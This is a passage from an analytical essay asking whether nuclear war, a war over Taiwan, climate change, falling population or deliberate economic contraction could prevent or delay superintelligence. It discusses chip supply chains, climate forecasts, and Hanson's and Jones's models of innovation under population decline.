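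How many people would starve also depends on how they responded. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* reviews work on "resilient foods", which could replace part of the lost harvest, and suggests field trials under simulated nuclear winter because the evidence is still thin. *Can a war cause human extinction?* reaches a reassuring answer from the death rates of past wars, but this is weak support because those wars included only two nuclear explosions.

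For AI development, where the survivors live matters more than how many there are. Australia, New Zealand and most of South America have farms, mines and universities, but no factory that makes advanced chips. They have some data centres, where AI researchers could keep working until the chips wore out. Replacements would have to come from places the war might have destroyed.

The five rivalries would affect the chip industry differently. A war between Russia and NATO could reach the Dutch and German companies that make the key machines. A war between China and the United States would probably include Taiwan. South Korea's chip factories are within easy range of North Korean missiles. But India and Pakistan could fight the largest of the regional wars in the table without hitting any leading chip factory, and a war between Israel and Iran would destroy some design offices and one large Intel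 site. If the experts are right that the danger is spread about evenly across the five rivalries, roughly two fifths of it comes from wars that would leave most advanced chipmaking physically intact. Famine and a collapse in trade could still hurt the industry, though the countries that make chips are mostly rich enough to outbid others for food.

### Where advanced chips come from

No other essential part of AI development is as concentrated as chipmaking. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors in 2019, and South Korea had the rest. Nearly all of Taiwan's share belonged to TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, including most of Nvidia's AI chips.

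Such factories depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company in the world, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, and directs it with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make smooth enough. Each machine contains over 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, and ASML has been shipping roughly fifty machines a year. Basic research on the technology began in the 1980s, and the first products made with it reached shops in 2019.

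Materials are almost as hard to replace. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings for this process, and a small district in North Carolina supplies much of the very pure quartz used in melting silicon. Many of these materials have substitutes, but a factory has to test each one for months because a trace of the wrong metal can ruin every chip on a wafer.

Chipmaking also depends on experienced engineers. A new factory produces many faulty chips at first, and engineers reduce the number by adjusting hundreds of steps, a skill they learn mostly from colleagues on the job. Even in peacetime, with funding and its own experienced staff flown in from Taiwan, TSMC needed three and a half years to take its first Arizona factory from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production at the end of 2024. It blamed a delay partly on a shortage of skilled workers.

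Production had begun to spread by the start of 2026. TSMC was making chips in Arizona one or two generations behind its best, including processors for Nvidia. Intel had started its most advanced process there too, Samsung was producing at a similar level in South Korea, and a Japanese newcomer, Rapidus, had made test chips. TSMC expected Arizona to hold about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity, but not until the end of the decade or later. Many of the Arizona processors still had to go to Taiwan for *packaging*, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Most of the special memory for AI chips came from South Korea.

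China's partly separate industry makes less advanced AI chips with older lithography machines, so losing Taiwan would drastically reduce the world's supply but not end it.

### A war over Taiwan

A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip factories without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Natural gas generates much of its electricity, and its gas stores last less than two weeks, so a blockade could cause power cuts within the first month. A wafer takes about three months to process, and an unplanned shutdown can ruin many of the unfinished wafers. Even with electricity, the factories would soon run short of coatings, gases and spare parts from Japan, Europe and the United States, and finished chips could not leave the island.

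Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion of Taiwan would make the company's factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the lithography machines remotely. An invader who captured the factories undamaged might therefore still be unable to make chips.

Such a war is much more likely than a large nuclear one. The experts' 25 percent by 2030 comes to about 5 percent a year. Members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) were further apart. One put a Chinese conflict with Taiwan at 15 percent over ten years, with perhaps a 40 percent chance that it would kill over a million people, and another thought a war between the United States and China more likely than not in that time. In the survey by Aylward and colleagues, 70 percent of respondents expected China to try to take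 Taiwan by force within a decade, up from 50 percent two years earlier. (These forecasts do not separate out a war that AI progress itself provokes.)

### How long the delay would last

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's factories elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. If Taiwan lost 200 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and ASML kept making fifty a year, replacing them would take four years, even if every new machine went to the replacement factories. A shortage of experienced staff would probably add to the delay, unless many of Taiwan's engineers escaped.

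The ranges below are rough judgements built on figures like these, and the uncertainty grows quickly towards the bottom.

| Event | Interruption to the supply of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Blockade of six months, factories intact | 1–2 years |
| Permanent loss of Taiwan's factories | 3–7 years |
| Loss of the factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 5–15 years |
| Loss of ASML and its main suppliers as well | 10–25 years |
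| Full-scale war between the United States and Russia | Decades, or much longer |

The fourth range is shorter than the three decades or more that the technology originally took to develop, because engineers would know that it works and would have the patents, many of the papers and hundreds of machines to take apart. The last range depends on whether survivors could rebuild an industrial society at all.

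Losing chip factories would probably delay superintelligence for less time than it disrupted the supply of chips. Chips already in data centres would keep working for years, and researchers could still improve their algorithms, though more slowly, since they need computing power for experiments. If developers were only a year or two from superintelligence when a war over Taiwan broke out, they might already have enough hardware to build it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are very sceptical about AI arriving soon, but in discussing nuclear war they see a fair chance that even a war involving NATO would stay limited enough not to delay advanced AI substantially.

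The loss of Taiwan's factories would fall far short of a catastrophe that blocks superintelligence. A seven-year delay could easily falsify a forecast for 2030, but over the centuries Chalmers allows, it would almost certainly be only a postponement. The loss is therefore not a defeater of his conclusion, although it is exactly the kind of unfavourable circumstance he had in mind.

A full-scale nuclear war could be a defeater for a century or more, but it is among the least likely of these events. If every nuclear war that killed 10 million people also ended AI development for good, the experts' rate of 0.26 percent a year would give a 5 percent chance of that happening within twenty years and a 23 percent chance within a century. Rethink Priorities' rate of 1.1 percent a year would raise those chances to 20 and 67 percent, so catastrophe would be the more likely outcome if superintelligence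 is a century away. But the 1.1 percent rate covers any nuclear war, including an exchange of a few weapons thousands of kilometres from the nearest chip factory.

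## Climate change and environmental breakdown

McDermott expected environmental catastrophe to lead to nuclear war, but warming might also bring down industrial society without a war. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, argued that humanity may go extinct before it produces "a single decent artificial intelligence". He trusted climate science because it belongs to the same body of science that gave us radio and the polio vaccine, whereas AI's main achievement had been to win board games. AI has done far more than that since, and the climate science he trusted does not predict extinction. He also thought another 3.8°C of warming was "coming for sure", about twice the further warming that the UN now projects by 2100.

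### Warming by 2100

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' climate plans with their goals. Its October 2026 report projects 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100 on current policies, and 2.6°C if governments keep their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). If they also meet their net-zero targets, warming stays below 2.1°C, according to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report. UNEP usually quotes levels that warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below, so on current policies there is roughly a one in three chance of more than 2.8°C.

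The projections were higher a decade ago. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP's figure for current policies was 3.1°C in 2024, though its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes some of the fall since then to changes in method. Emissions have not begun to fall, but Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that their growth slowed from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016, and that they hardly changed in 2025. Many studies of extreme warming assume that emissions will rise steeply all century, which this slowdown makes less likely.

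Extreme warming could still happen if the climate reacts more strongly than expected. The latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called for research into the worst outcomes and wrote that the IPCC leaves an 18 percent chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C. That looks too high, because the IPCC's likely range covers at least two thirds of the probability, which leaves at most about 17 percent for everything above 4°C if the rest is split evenly. But even a 5 percent chance would matter, because a sensitivity of 4.5°C means 50 percent more warming than the best estimate, though some of the extra warming would arrive after 2100 because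 the oceans heat up slowly.

Kemp and colleagues also point to feedbacks that models often leave out, such as carbon released by thawing permafrost and fires in the Amazon. The most dramatic is the breakup of low clouds over the oceans, which warmed the world by a further 8°C in one simulation. This happened at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a level that Kemp and colleagues say the air could approach by the end of the century. The air now holds about 430, and at today's emissions it would hold 600 to 650 by 2100. Reaching 1,200 would therefore take until a later century or require burning far more fuel.

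### How warming could bring down industrial society

Crop failure is the most direct route from climate change to collapse. A bad harvest in one region normally does little harm if others have grain to sell, but warming makes it more likely that major exporters will have bad harvests in the same year. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four largest maize exporters, which supply 87 percent of global maize exports. In any given year, the chance that all four lose more than a tenth of their crop is 7 percent at 2°C of warming and 86 percent at 4°C.

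These losses would raise food prices everywhere and could starve people in countries that import their grain. They are far smaller than the losses in a severe nuclear winter, and the countries that make chips could again outbid others for food. The maize study also assumes that breeders will not develop more heat-tolerant plants, and farmers could respond to the loss of a tenth of the world's maize by feeding less of it to animals.

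Heat can also kill people directly or make outdoor work impossible. The IPCC projects that half to three quarters of humanity could face life-threatening heat and humidity by 2100, though this may mean only a few weeks a year. Kemp and colleagues calculated that by 2070 about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, up from about 30 million today. Parts of the Sahara are that hot now. The calculation assumes high emissions, fast population growth and 2.8°C of warming by 2070, which UNEP does not project until 2100 under current policies.

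Many of these places have weak governments, and Kemp and colleagues warn of a "belt of instability". People who cannot farm or work outdoors would try to leave, and neighbouring countries might close their borders or break down too. The suffering could be enormous, but the countries most at risk have few advanced chip factories or large AI laboratories. Rich countries can also protect the industries they value. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government cut off irrigation to large areas of farmland while the chip factories kept running, partly on trucked-in water.

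A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change continues by itself. According to modelling that Kemp and colleagues cite, about 2°C of warming starts a loss of ice from West Antarctica that cooling back to today's temperature would not undo. At 6 to 9°C, East Antarctica could slowly add more than 40 metres to sea level. Crossing one threshold can also make another easier to cross. But ice sheets take centuries or millennia to melt, so a threshold crossed in 2050 may do most of its damage long after 2100. Cities and factories could move in that time, at great cost.

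Kemp and colleagues worry most about how these effects might combine. A failed harvest could lead governments to ban food exports, which could bring down a weak state. Its refugees and debts would then burden its neighbours. Each shock might be bearable alone, but together they could spread through the world's trade and banking systems, as the financial crisis of 2007–08 did. This is the most plausible way for warming to cause a collapse. It is also the hardest to assess, because nobody has a tested model of how such failures spread. Kemp and colleagues do not estimate how likely it is. They argue only that scientists have studied it too little.

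### Insolvency and economic damage

*Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report by British actuaries and the University of Exeter, applies insurance methods to the same problem. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. Common carbon budgets, by contrast, give only an even chance of keeping warming well below 2°C. The planet would be "insolvent" if damage to nature left people without enough of the food, water and other services that society depends on.

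The best-known figure from Trust and colleagues is a loss of half the world's economic output between 2070 and 2090. It comes from an earlier report that used a reverse stress test, in which analysts assume a failure and work backwards to what could cause it. The method is good at finding dangers that a forecast would miss, but it gives no probability. They also recommend starting from the highest damage estimate and lowering it only when evidence shows it is too high. This rule is sensible for deciding how much protection to buy, but it would make a forecast too pessimistic.

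Trust and colleagues report that economists' estimates of the losses from 3°C of warming by 2100 range from 2 percent of world output (Nordhaus and Boyer) to 44 percent (Bilal and Känzig), and that other methods give losses of up to 63 percent. They object that the lowest estimate is based on the assumption that 87 percent of the economy is practically immune to climate change.

In December 2025, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research retracted one of the most influential estimates of the cost of climate change, as Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025) reports. Their study, published in *Nature* in April 2024, had put the cost at $38 trillion a year by 2049. Critics had found anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan and errors in the statistics. Recalculation lowered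 the estimated loss in 2100 from about 62 percent of world output to about 23 percent, according to Particle.news' *Nature Retracts Influential Climate‑Economy Study Over Major Data, Method Flaws*.

The loss by mid-century changed much less in the researchers' own revision, from 19 to 17 percent. They still conclude that the damage will cost more than preventing it, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They planned to resubmit the study.

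The retraction also affects work that relied on the study. A network of central banks had just built the study's estimate into its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. *Planetary Solvency* cites those scenarios for a 15 percent loss by 2050 and says even that may be an underestimate. The actuaries' general warning does not depend on this figure, but the figure does not independently confirm the Potsdam study because it relies on the same evidence.

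All these percentages compare the future economy with one without climate change, so a loss of 44 percent does not mean that people in 2100 will be 44 percent poorer than people today. The table shows how large the world economy would be in 2100, as a multiple of today's, if it would have grown by 1 or 2 percent a year without climate change.

| Loss from climate change in 2100 | With 1% growth | With 2% growth |
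|---|---|---|
| 2% (Nordhaus and Boyer) | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 23% (Potsdam study, recalculated) | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 44% (Bilal and Känzig) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 63% (highest estimate) | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Only the highest loss combined with slow growth leaves the world poorer than it is now. That is far from a collapse, but the models partly assume this result. Trust and colleagues point out that the Potsdam method rules out a recession however bad the climate shocks become, and leaves out tipping points, sea level rise and conflict. They compare it to assessing the risk of the *Titanic* hitting an iceberg without allowing for the ship sinking. The estimates therefore provide evidence that the effects economists can measure will not end industrial society, but little about the chain of failures that worries Kemp and colleagues.

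### The case against collapse

Halstead (2022), in *Climate change & longtermism*, examined how warming might threaten humanity's long-term future and found the risk of extinction low. He thought warming above 6°C had become less likely than people once believed. He also concluded that even extreme warming would not destroy agriculture worldwide, although it would seriously harm the poorest countries. He did not expect tipping points to cause extinction. Nineteen experts vetted the review, according to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*.

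Toby Ord is only slightly more worried. In *The Precipice*, he estimated about a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and gave the same figure for all other environmental damage.

Halstead and Kemp disagree less than their titles suggest, because Halstead mainly asks whether warming could end humanity's prospects for good, while Kemp and colleagues also consider outcomes in which a tenth or a quarter of the population dies. They differ most over what to infer from the lack of a convincing route to collapse. Halstead treats it as evidence that collapse is unlikely. Kemp and colleagues reply, in effect, that few people have looked for one, since the IPCC's reports give less space to warming above 3°C than its probability justifies.

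Halstead is more convincing about extinction. Extinction would require every habitable region to stop supporting people, and warming would leave many cooler regions able to grow food. His review gives less reason to think AI development would continue, because trade could break down and the chip industry could lose its suppliers even if farming continued worldwide.

Scaruffi added that the world is using up its cheap oil, minerals and phosphates, so keeping what people already have will take more and more effort. This could cause a slow regression even without much warming. Energy has become less of a worry since he wrote, because solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Phosphates are harder to replace, because no other element can substitute for phosphorus in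 plants, but farmers waste much of what they spread, and some could be recovered from sewage.

### Decades of warming and years of AI development

UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Long-term average warming is now just below 1.5°C. Together, these figures give a rough idea of how much warmer the world would be by the time superintelligence arrived.

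| Years until superintelligence | Further warming at today's emissions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1°C | 1.6°C |
| 20 | 0.4°C | 1.9°C |
| 75 | 1.5°C | 3.0°C |
| 300 | 6°C | 7.5°C |

The last row is an extreme case, since it assumes nobody reduces emissions for three centuries. The first two rows could be slightly too low. Air pollution hides about 0.5°C of warming by reflecting sunlight, and warming speeds up as countries clean their air, according to Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan*. Even if all the hidden warming appeared within twenty years, the total would be about 2.4°C.

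If superintelligence is five years away, it will arrive in a climate much like today's. There will be worse floods and heatwaves, and perhaps a serious food crisis, but AI companies have kept growing through the disasters of recent years. If it is twenty years away, large simultaneous harvest failures become a real possibility. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, the 17 percent loss by mid-century in the revised Potsdam estimate would still leave it about a third larger than today's.

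Chalmers' longer timescale of centuries includes the period when sea levels rise by metres and when a high climate sensitivity would have had time to take full effect. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2250 therefore has to take climate collapse seriously. But nobody can say how likely it is, and people would also have far longer to adapt and to stop emissions, or to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

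The hazard from climate change is close to zero now and rises with temperature, so a constant annual hazard, which is a fair approximation for nuclear war, describes it badly. Suppose the yearly chance that climate change blocks superintelligence starts at zero and climbs steadily to 0.1 percent after a century. The total risk over the century would be about 5 percent, but the risk over the first twenty years would be only 0.2 percent. A constant hazard with the same total would put the risk over those twenty years at about 1 percent.

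### Climate change as a cause of war

Climate change does its direct damage slowly, and the countries that build AI are among the least affected. A war can destroy their factories within hours. Warming may therefore matter more for AI by raising the risk of war than through direct damage, much as in McDermott's sequence.

The evidence for that effect is mixed. Kemp and colleagues call the relationship between climate and conflict complicated and say warming may be a risk factor, especially where ethnic conflict already exists. Most of the evidence is about fighting within countries, which is a poor guide to how nuclear powers behave. India and Pakistan are the most obvious candidates for a nuclear war over climate, because both depend on the Indus and its tributaries and both face extreme heat. India suspended the treaty that divides those rivers in April 2025, but it did so because of a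 terrorist attack rather than a water shortage. Warming seems less likely to cause a war over Taiwan, which would do far more harm to chipmaking.

Even a weak effect of warming on war could outweigh the direct risk from warming. The nuclear experts put the chance of a war that kills 10 million people at 0.26 percent a year. If one such war in five would block superintelligence, and warming made these wars 20 percent more frequent on average over a century, it would add about 0.01 percentage points a year to the risk, or 1 percentage point over the century. That is ten times Ord's figure for climate change, although the comparison is loose because Ord counts only permanent losses. Over the next twenty years the increase would be at most 0.2 percentage points, and probably much less, since little of the warming will have happened. The experts' estimate may already include part of this increase,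 if they took climate change into account.

Warming could also lengthen the delay after a war or a pandemic. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, one that stays dormant until something else goes wrong. Survivors would have to rebuild with less reliable harvests, and some of the old farmland might be too hot or dry to use. The danger would be greater if governments had been cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so if a war stopped the spraying, the warming they had offset would return abruptly.

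## Falling population and shrinking economies

Technology could also stop advancing without any war, famine or epidemic. If people have too few children, each generation of researchers will be smaller than the last, and discoveries may become rare before anyone builds human-level AI. Technology would then stagnate, with people keeping what they know but adding hardly anything to it.

### When world population will peak

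A population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children on average, or slightly more where many children die young. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity has probably fallen below replacement for the first time in its history. The exact year is uncertain, though Fernández-Villaverde had earlier put it at 2023 in an interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. The two economists studied 236 countries and territories and found a separate downward trend in fertility in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off in any. They suspect that modern life discourages people from having a third child and makes it easier to have none, and they see no economic mechanism that would push fertility back up.

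Population keeps growing for decades after fertility drops, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The UN (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and only a slight fall by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's model puts the peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻. The UN has also lowered its forecast, and now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier.

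Some of the countries that matter most for AI will lose population first. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) reports projected population losses of 156 million in China, 18 million in Japan and 6.5 million in South Korea over the next 25 years.

### Why innovation might grind to a halt

The economist Robin Hanson discusses how a shrinking economy affects innovation in *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. People make the easiest discoveries first, which slows progress, but they also become richer and better equipped, which speeds it up. World growth has been approximately exponential for a long time, so Hanson infers that these effects roughly cancel out.

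In a shrinking economy, the easy discoveries have already been made, and the resources that used to make up for this are dwindling. If the economy falls to 40 percent of its peak, Hanson argues, people will innovate at no more than 40 percent of the peak rate. They will also lose economies of scale, and complicated systems that engineers now replace periodically will instead get increasingly expensive repairs or fall out of use. Innovation "grinds to a halt" and recovers only when the economy has regained its old size.

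One of the blog's readers objected that 40 percent of the old rate is a slowdown, not a halt. That is true for any given year, but an economy that halves every sixty years shrinks to a thirty-second of its peak after three centuries, and the total work it will ever do is finite.

### Hanson's calculation

Whether the decline matters for AI depends on that amount. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson measures it in years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. He assumes that the economy doubles every *D* years until it peaks, then halves every *H* years forever.

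Set the economy's size at the peak to 1. Everything it produces during the endless decline comes to *H*/ln 2. Had it kept growing instead, it would have produced (*D*/ln 2)(2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) in the first *T* years. The two totals are equal when

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*).

So the whole decline, however long it lasts, yields only as much innovation as *T* more years of growth would have. Hanson takes *D* as 23.9 years, the world economy's average doubling time since 1980, and assumes the economy shrinks as fast as the population. Writing around 2024, he puts the peak thirty years later. The last column below repeats his calculation with the UN's later peak, about sixty years away.

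| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation left after the peak | Total, peak in 30 years | Total, peak in 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 | 88 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 | 103 |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 | 122 |

(Hanson gives 1.68 children for the last row, which doesn't fit the replacement rate used for the other two rows.) Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's guesses for future fertility cover the whole range, from about 1 child per woman in East Asia to 1.8 in very religious societies.

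Hanson concludes that at most a century's worth of innovation is left, and maybe only half a century's. If people build cheap human-level AI in that time, machines can replace the missing workers and growth continues. He thinks meeting that deadline will be "quite a challenge", and that deliberately slowing AI down makes it harder.

The formula is sound, but this last step is an unsupported judgement, because Hanson doesn't estimate how much innovation human-level AI requires. He also counts innovation of every kind, and AI's share can rise while the total falls. An economy that shrank by half but devoted four times as large a share of its effort to AI would do twice as much AI research as before.

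Hanson also simplifies by assuming a sudden switch from growth to decline. Income per person may still be rising when population starts to fall, in which case the economy peaks after the population. He grants that the economy might peak before or after the population does.

### Jones's Empty Planet

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached the same conclusion more formally. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the standard theory that growth comes from new ideas and that people are the source of ideas. In its simplest form his model has three equations:

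- *Y* = *A* × *N*. Total output *Y* is the stock of knowledge *A* times the number of people *N*, so income per person is just *A*. One person's use of an idea leaves it available to everyone else, so knowledge raises the output of all of them at once.
- Growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N*. Twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, and *α* measures how productive they are at it.
- *N* = *N*₀ × e^(−*ηt*). Population starts at *N*₀ and shrinks at a constant rate *η*.

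With a constant population, the second equation gives a constant growth rate, and living standards rise exponentially forever. If the population shrinks, the growth rate falls too, by the same percentage every year. If *g* is the growth rate at the start, it is *g* × e^(−*ηt*) after *t* years. The sum of all future growth is then *g*/*η*, which is finite, so income per person levels off at e^(*g*/*η*) times its starting value while the population dwindles towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

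Suppose knowledge grows by 1 percent a year today and population falls by 1 percent a year. Then *g*/*η* is 1, and income never exceeds e (about 2.7) times its present level.

This version is generous because it assumes ideas stay as easy to find as they are now. In a second version, each advance in knowledge makes the next proportional advance harder. When Jones calibrates that effect to case studies of research productivity, the ceiling drops to between 1.6 and 1.9 times current income. The last column uses the lower of these settings.

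| Years from now | Population | Growth of knowledge, first version | Income, first version | Income, ideas getting harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.37% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 14% | 0.14% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007% | 2.7 | 1.6 |

With a constant population, the first version would have made people about 150 times richer after 500 years.

Kortum (2022), discussing the paper at a conference, found it hard to worry about the last million people on Earth if they are "only 2.7 times richer than us". That is reasonable as a comment on living standards, but AI depends on whether knowledge gets far enough before it levels off. If human-level AI requires twice today's knowledge, a shrinking population in the first version gets there in 118 years, compared with 69 for a stable one. In the second version, a stable population needs about 230 years and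 a shrinking one never gets there. In that case, falling population would be a situational defeater in Chalmers' sense, because a stable population would have succeeded.

The result holds under many changes to the model. Hanson added capital, such as machines and buildings, and found that innovation still stops. Jones notes that if knowledge also decays, living standards fall instead of levelling off, which would turn stagnation into regression. He mentions Tasmania, whose people lost technology over thousands of years.

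In a richer version of the model, where couples choose how many children to have, a government can restore growth by subsidising larger families. But waiting makes the problem worse, because each child adds less to knowledge as the stock of knowledge per person rises. Once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. Jones does not offer any of this as a forecast.

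### More researchers from fewer people

Most people never do research, so a smaller population need not mean fewer researchers. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on "finding new Einteins [sic]", the talented people whom poverty in China and India and barriers against women have kept out of research. If one person in a thousand does research now and population falls by 1 percent a year, gradually raising that share to one in a hundred would keep the number of researchers constant for 230 years.

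That would carry research through most of the period Chalmers allows, though research needs funding, and an older population has more pensioners to support. Rich countries have also already drawn on this reserve. Jones attributes about 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual American growth since the 1950s to temporary gains of this general kind. Hanson observes that firms and governments have long tried to get more innovation out of the existing economy, without much success. One of his readers was more hopeful, and guessed that with better institutions even a tenth of today's population could innovate faster than the world does now.

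Large families could also reverse the decline. Jones points to the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If such groups keep their birth rates, they will eventually outnumber everyone else. For example, if a group that makes up 1 percent of humanity grows by 2 percent a year while the rest shrinks by 1 percent, world population stops falling after about 130 years, at 40 percent of its original level, and then rises. This makes a permanent Empty Planet unlikely, but it would do little to stop the decline over the next hundred years. The argument also assumes that the children of these families will have large families too, and that enough of them will become researchers.

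A population peak in the 2080s, as the UN projects, would do even less to sustain innovation. A peak then instead of in the 2050s adds thirty years to Hanson's total but only postpones the decline, and after the recent revisions the later date looks like the optimistic case.

### Machines that find ideas

AI systems that do research change the model at its root, since the Empty Planet follows only if people are the sole source of ideas. Jones acknowledged in 2022 that AI might keep living standards rising despite a falling population. In the simplest case, the second equation becomes

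growth rate of *A* = *α* × (*N* + *M*),

where *M* is the number of AI researchers, counted by how many humans would do the same work. As *N* goes to zero, growth now settles at *α* × *M*. In the worked example, machines equal to a tenth of today's population would keep knowledge growing by 0.1 percent a year indefinitely. If better knowledge in turn yields more and better machines, *M* rises with *A* and growth accelerates.

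Adding *N* and *M* treats a machine as a full substitute for a person, which it isn't yet. Research consists of many tasks, and people still have to do some of them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks weak links, and notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. As long as only humans can do one essential task, a shrinking population still limits research.

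Partial automation can still offset population decline for a long time. Suppose machines take over nine tenths of research tasks at no cost, and the researchers move to the remaining tenth. Each of those tasks then has ten times as many people working on it, so research can proceed up to ten times as fast. A population shrinking by 1 percent a year would take 230 years to cancel a tenfold gain.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model with weak links in the production of both goods and ideas, and fitted it to American data since 1950. In the model, automation produces ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic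 growth* (2026), considers even the fast case too slow, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in that scenario. They disagree about how soon the last human tasks will be automated, but growth speeds up in all of these scenarios.

Claude's share of Anthropic's research in 2026 is direct evidence that *M* is no longer zero. METR estimated that the pace of research there had doubled. If AI caused that doubling, and research in general sped up as much, the gain would offset seventy years of population decline at 1 percent a year. A speed-up of 1.1 times, the low end of METR's range, would offset ten years.

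Timing is the biggest problem for Hanson's argument. On the earliest projection, world population starts to fall in 2056, and AI systems were already doing part of the research in 2026. For the great pause to come first, AI would have to stall soon, at a level where it can't make up for the missing people, and stay there for decades. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner doubts that anyone can forecast much about the world after an AI boom, including birth rates.

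### Contraction by choice

Supporters of *degrowth* want the economy to shrink. They hold that endless growth in the use of energy and materials is impossible, and that people could live better in a smaller economy with more sharing and redistribution. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) applied the idea to AI in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. He imagines that engineers have solved the technical problem of giving a superintelligence the goals they intend, and that it then emerges in an economy with hardly any limits on markets.

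In such an economy, the firms that keep the most earnings grow fastest and crowd out the rest. A firm keeps more by paying less in wages, dividends and taxes. When machines can also do the work of managers and investors, competition pushes wages down to subsistence or to nothing, and payments to owners towards zero. Firms end up producing mainly for one another. Pueyo finds some hope in this, because the rich would also lose their place and so have a reason to support a different system.

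That system would put markets under democratic control and judge firms by their social and environmental record. Pueyo expects people to decide democratically how far to develop AI, and he doesn't propose a ban. He adds in passing that weaker competition "could moderate the pace of technological change". Any contraction would presumably also slow innovation for the reasons Hanson gives, and the contraction could begin at once. If the world economy started halving every sixty years from today, Hanson's formula would leave 43 years' worth of innovation instead of 73.

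This is a motivational defeater, and like a ban, it would do little to prevent superintelligence if only one country adopted it. Pueyo makes reform of the international economy a key early step. He also warns that the change has to come before governments and firms depend on computers too heavily to turn back. He thinks this possible point of no return could come well before superintelligence.

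## Whether a damaged civilisation could still build AI

Nearly every catastrophe would leave survivors who could eventually resume AI research. Such a catastrophe would prevent superintelligence only if the survivors took too long to rebuild, so assessing the argument requires an estimate of how fast societies recover from disasters.

### Plague, depression and war

The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and about a tenth of humanity. A Happier World, a video series summarising a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, reports that the plague did little harm to Europe's technology or economy, although the population took two centuries to recover. Gutenberg was printing books about a hundred years after the plague arrived.

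Some historians think the plague even helped, because it left survivors with more wealth per head and the shortage of labour gave employers a reason to use machines. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher on global catastrophes, notes in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022) that this is disputed. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains had vanished within a century.

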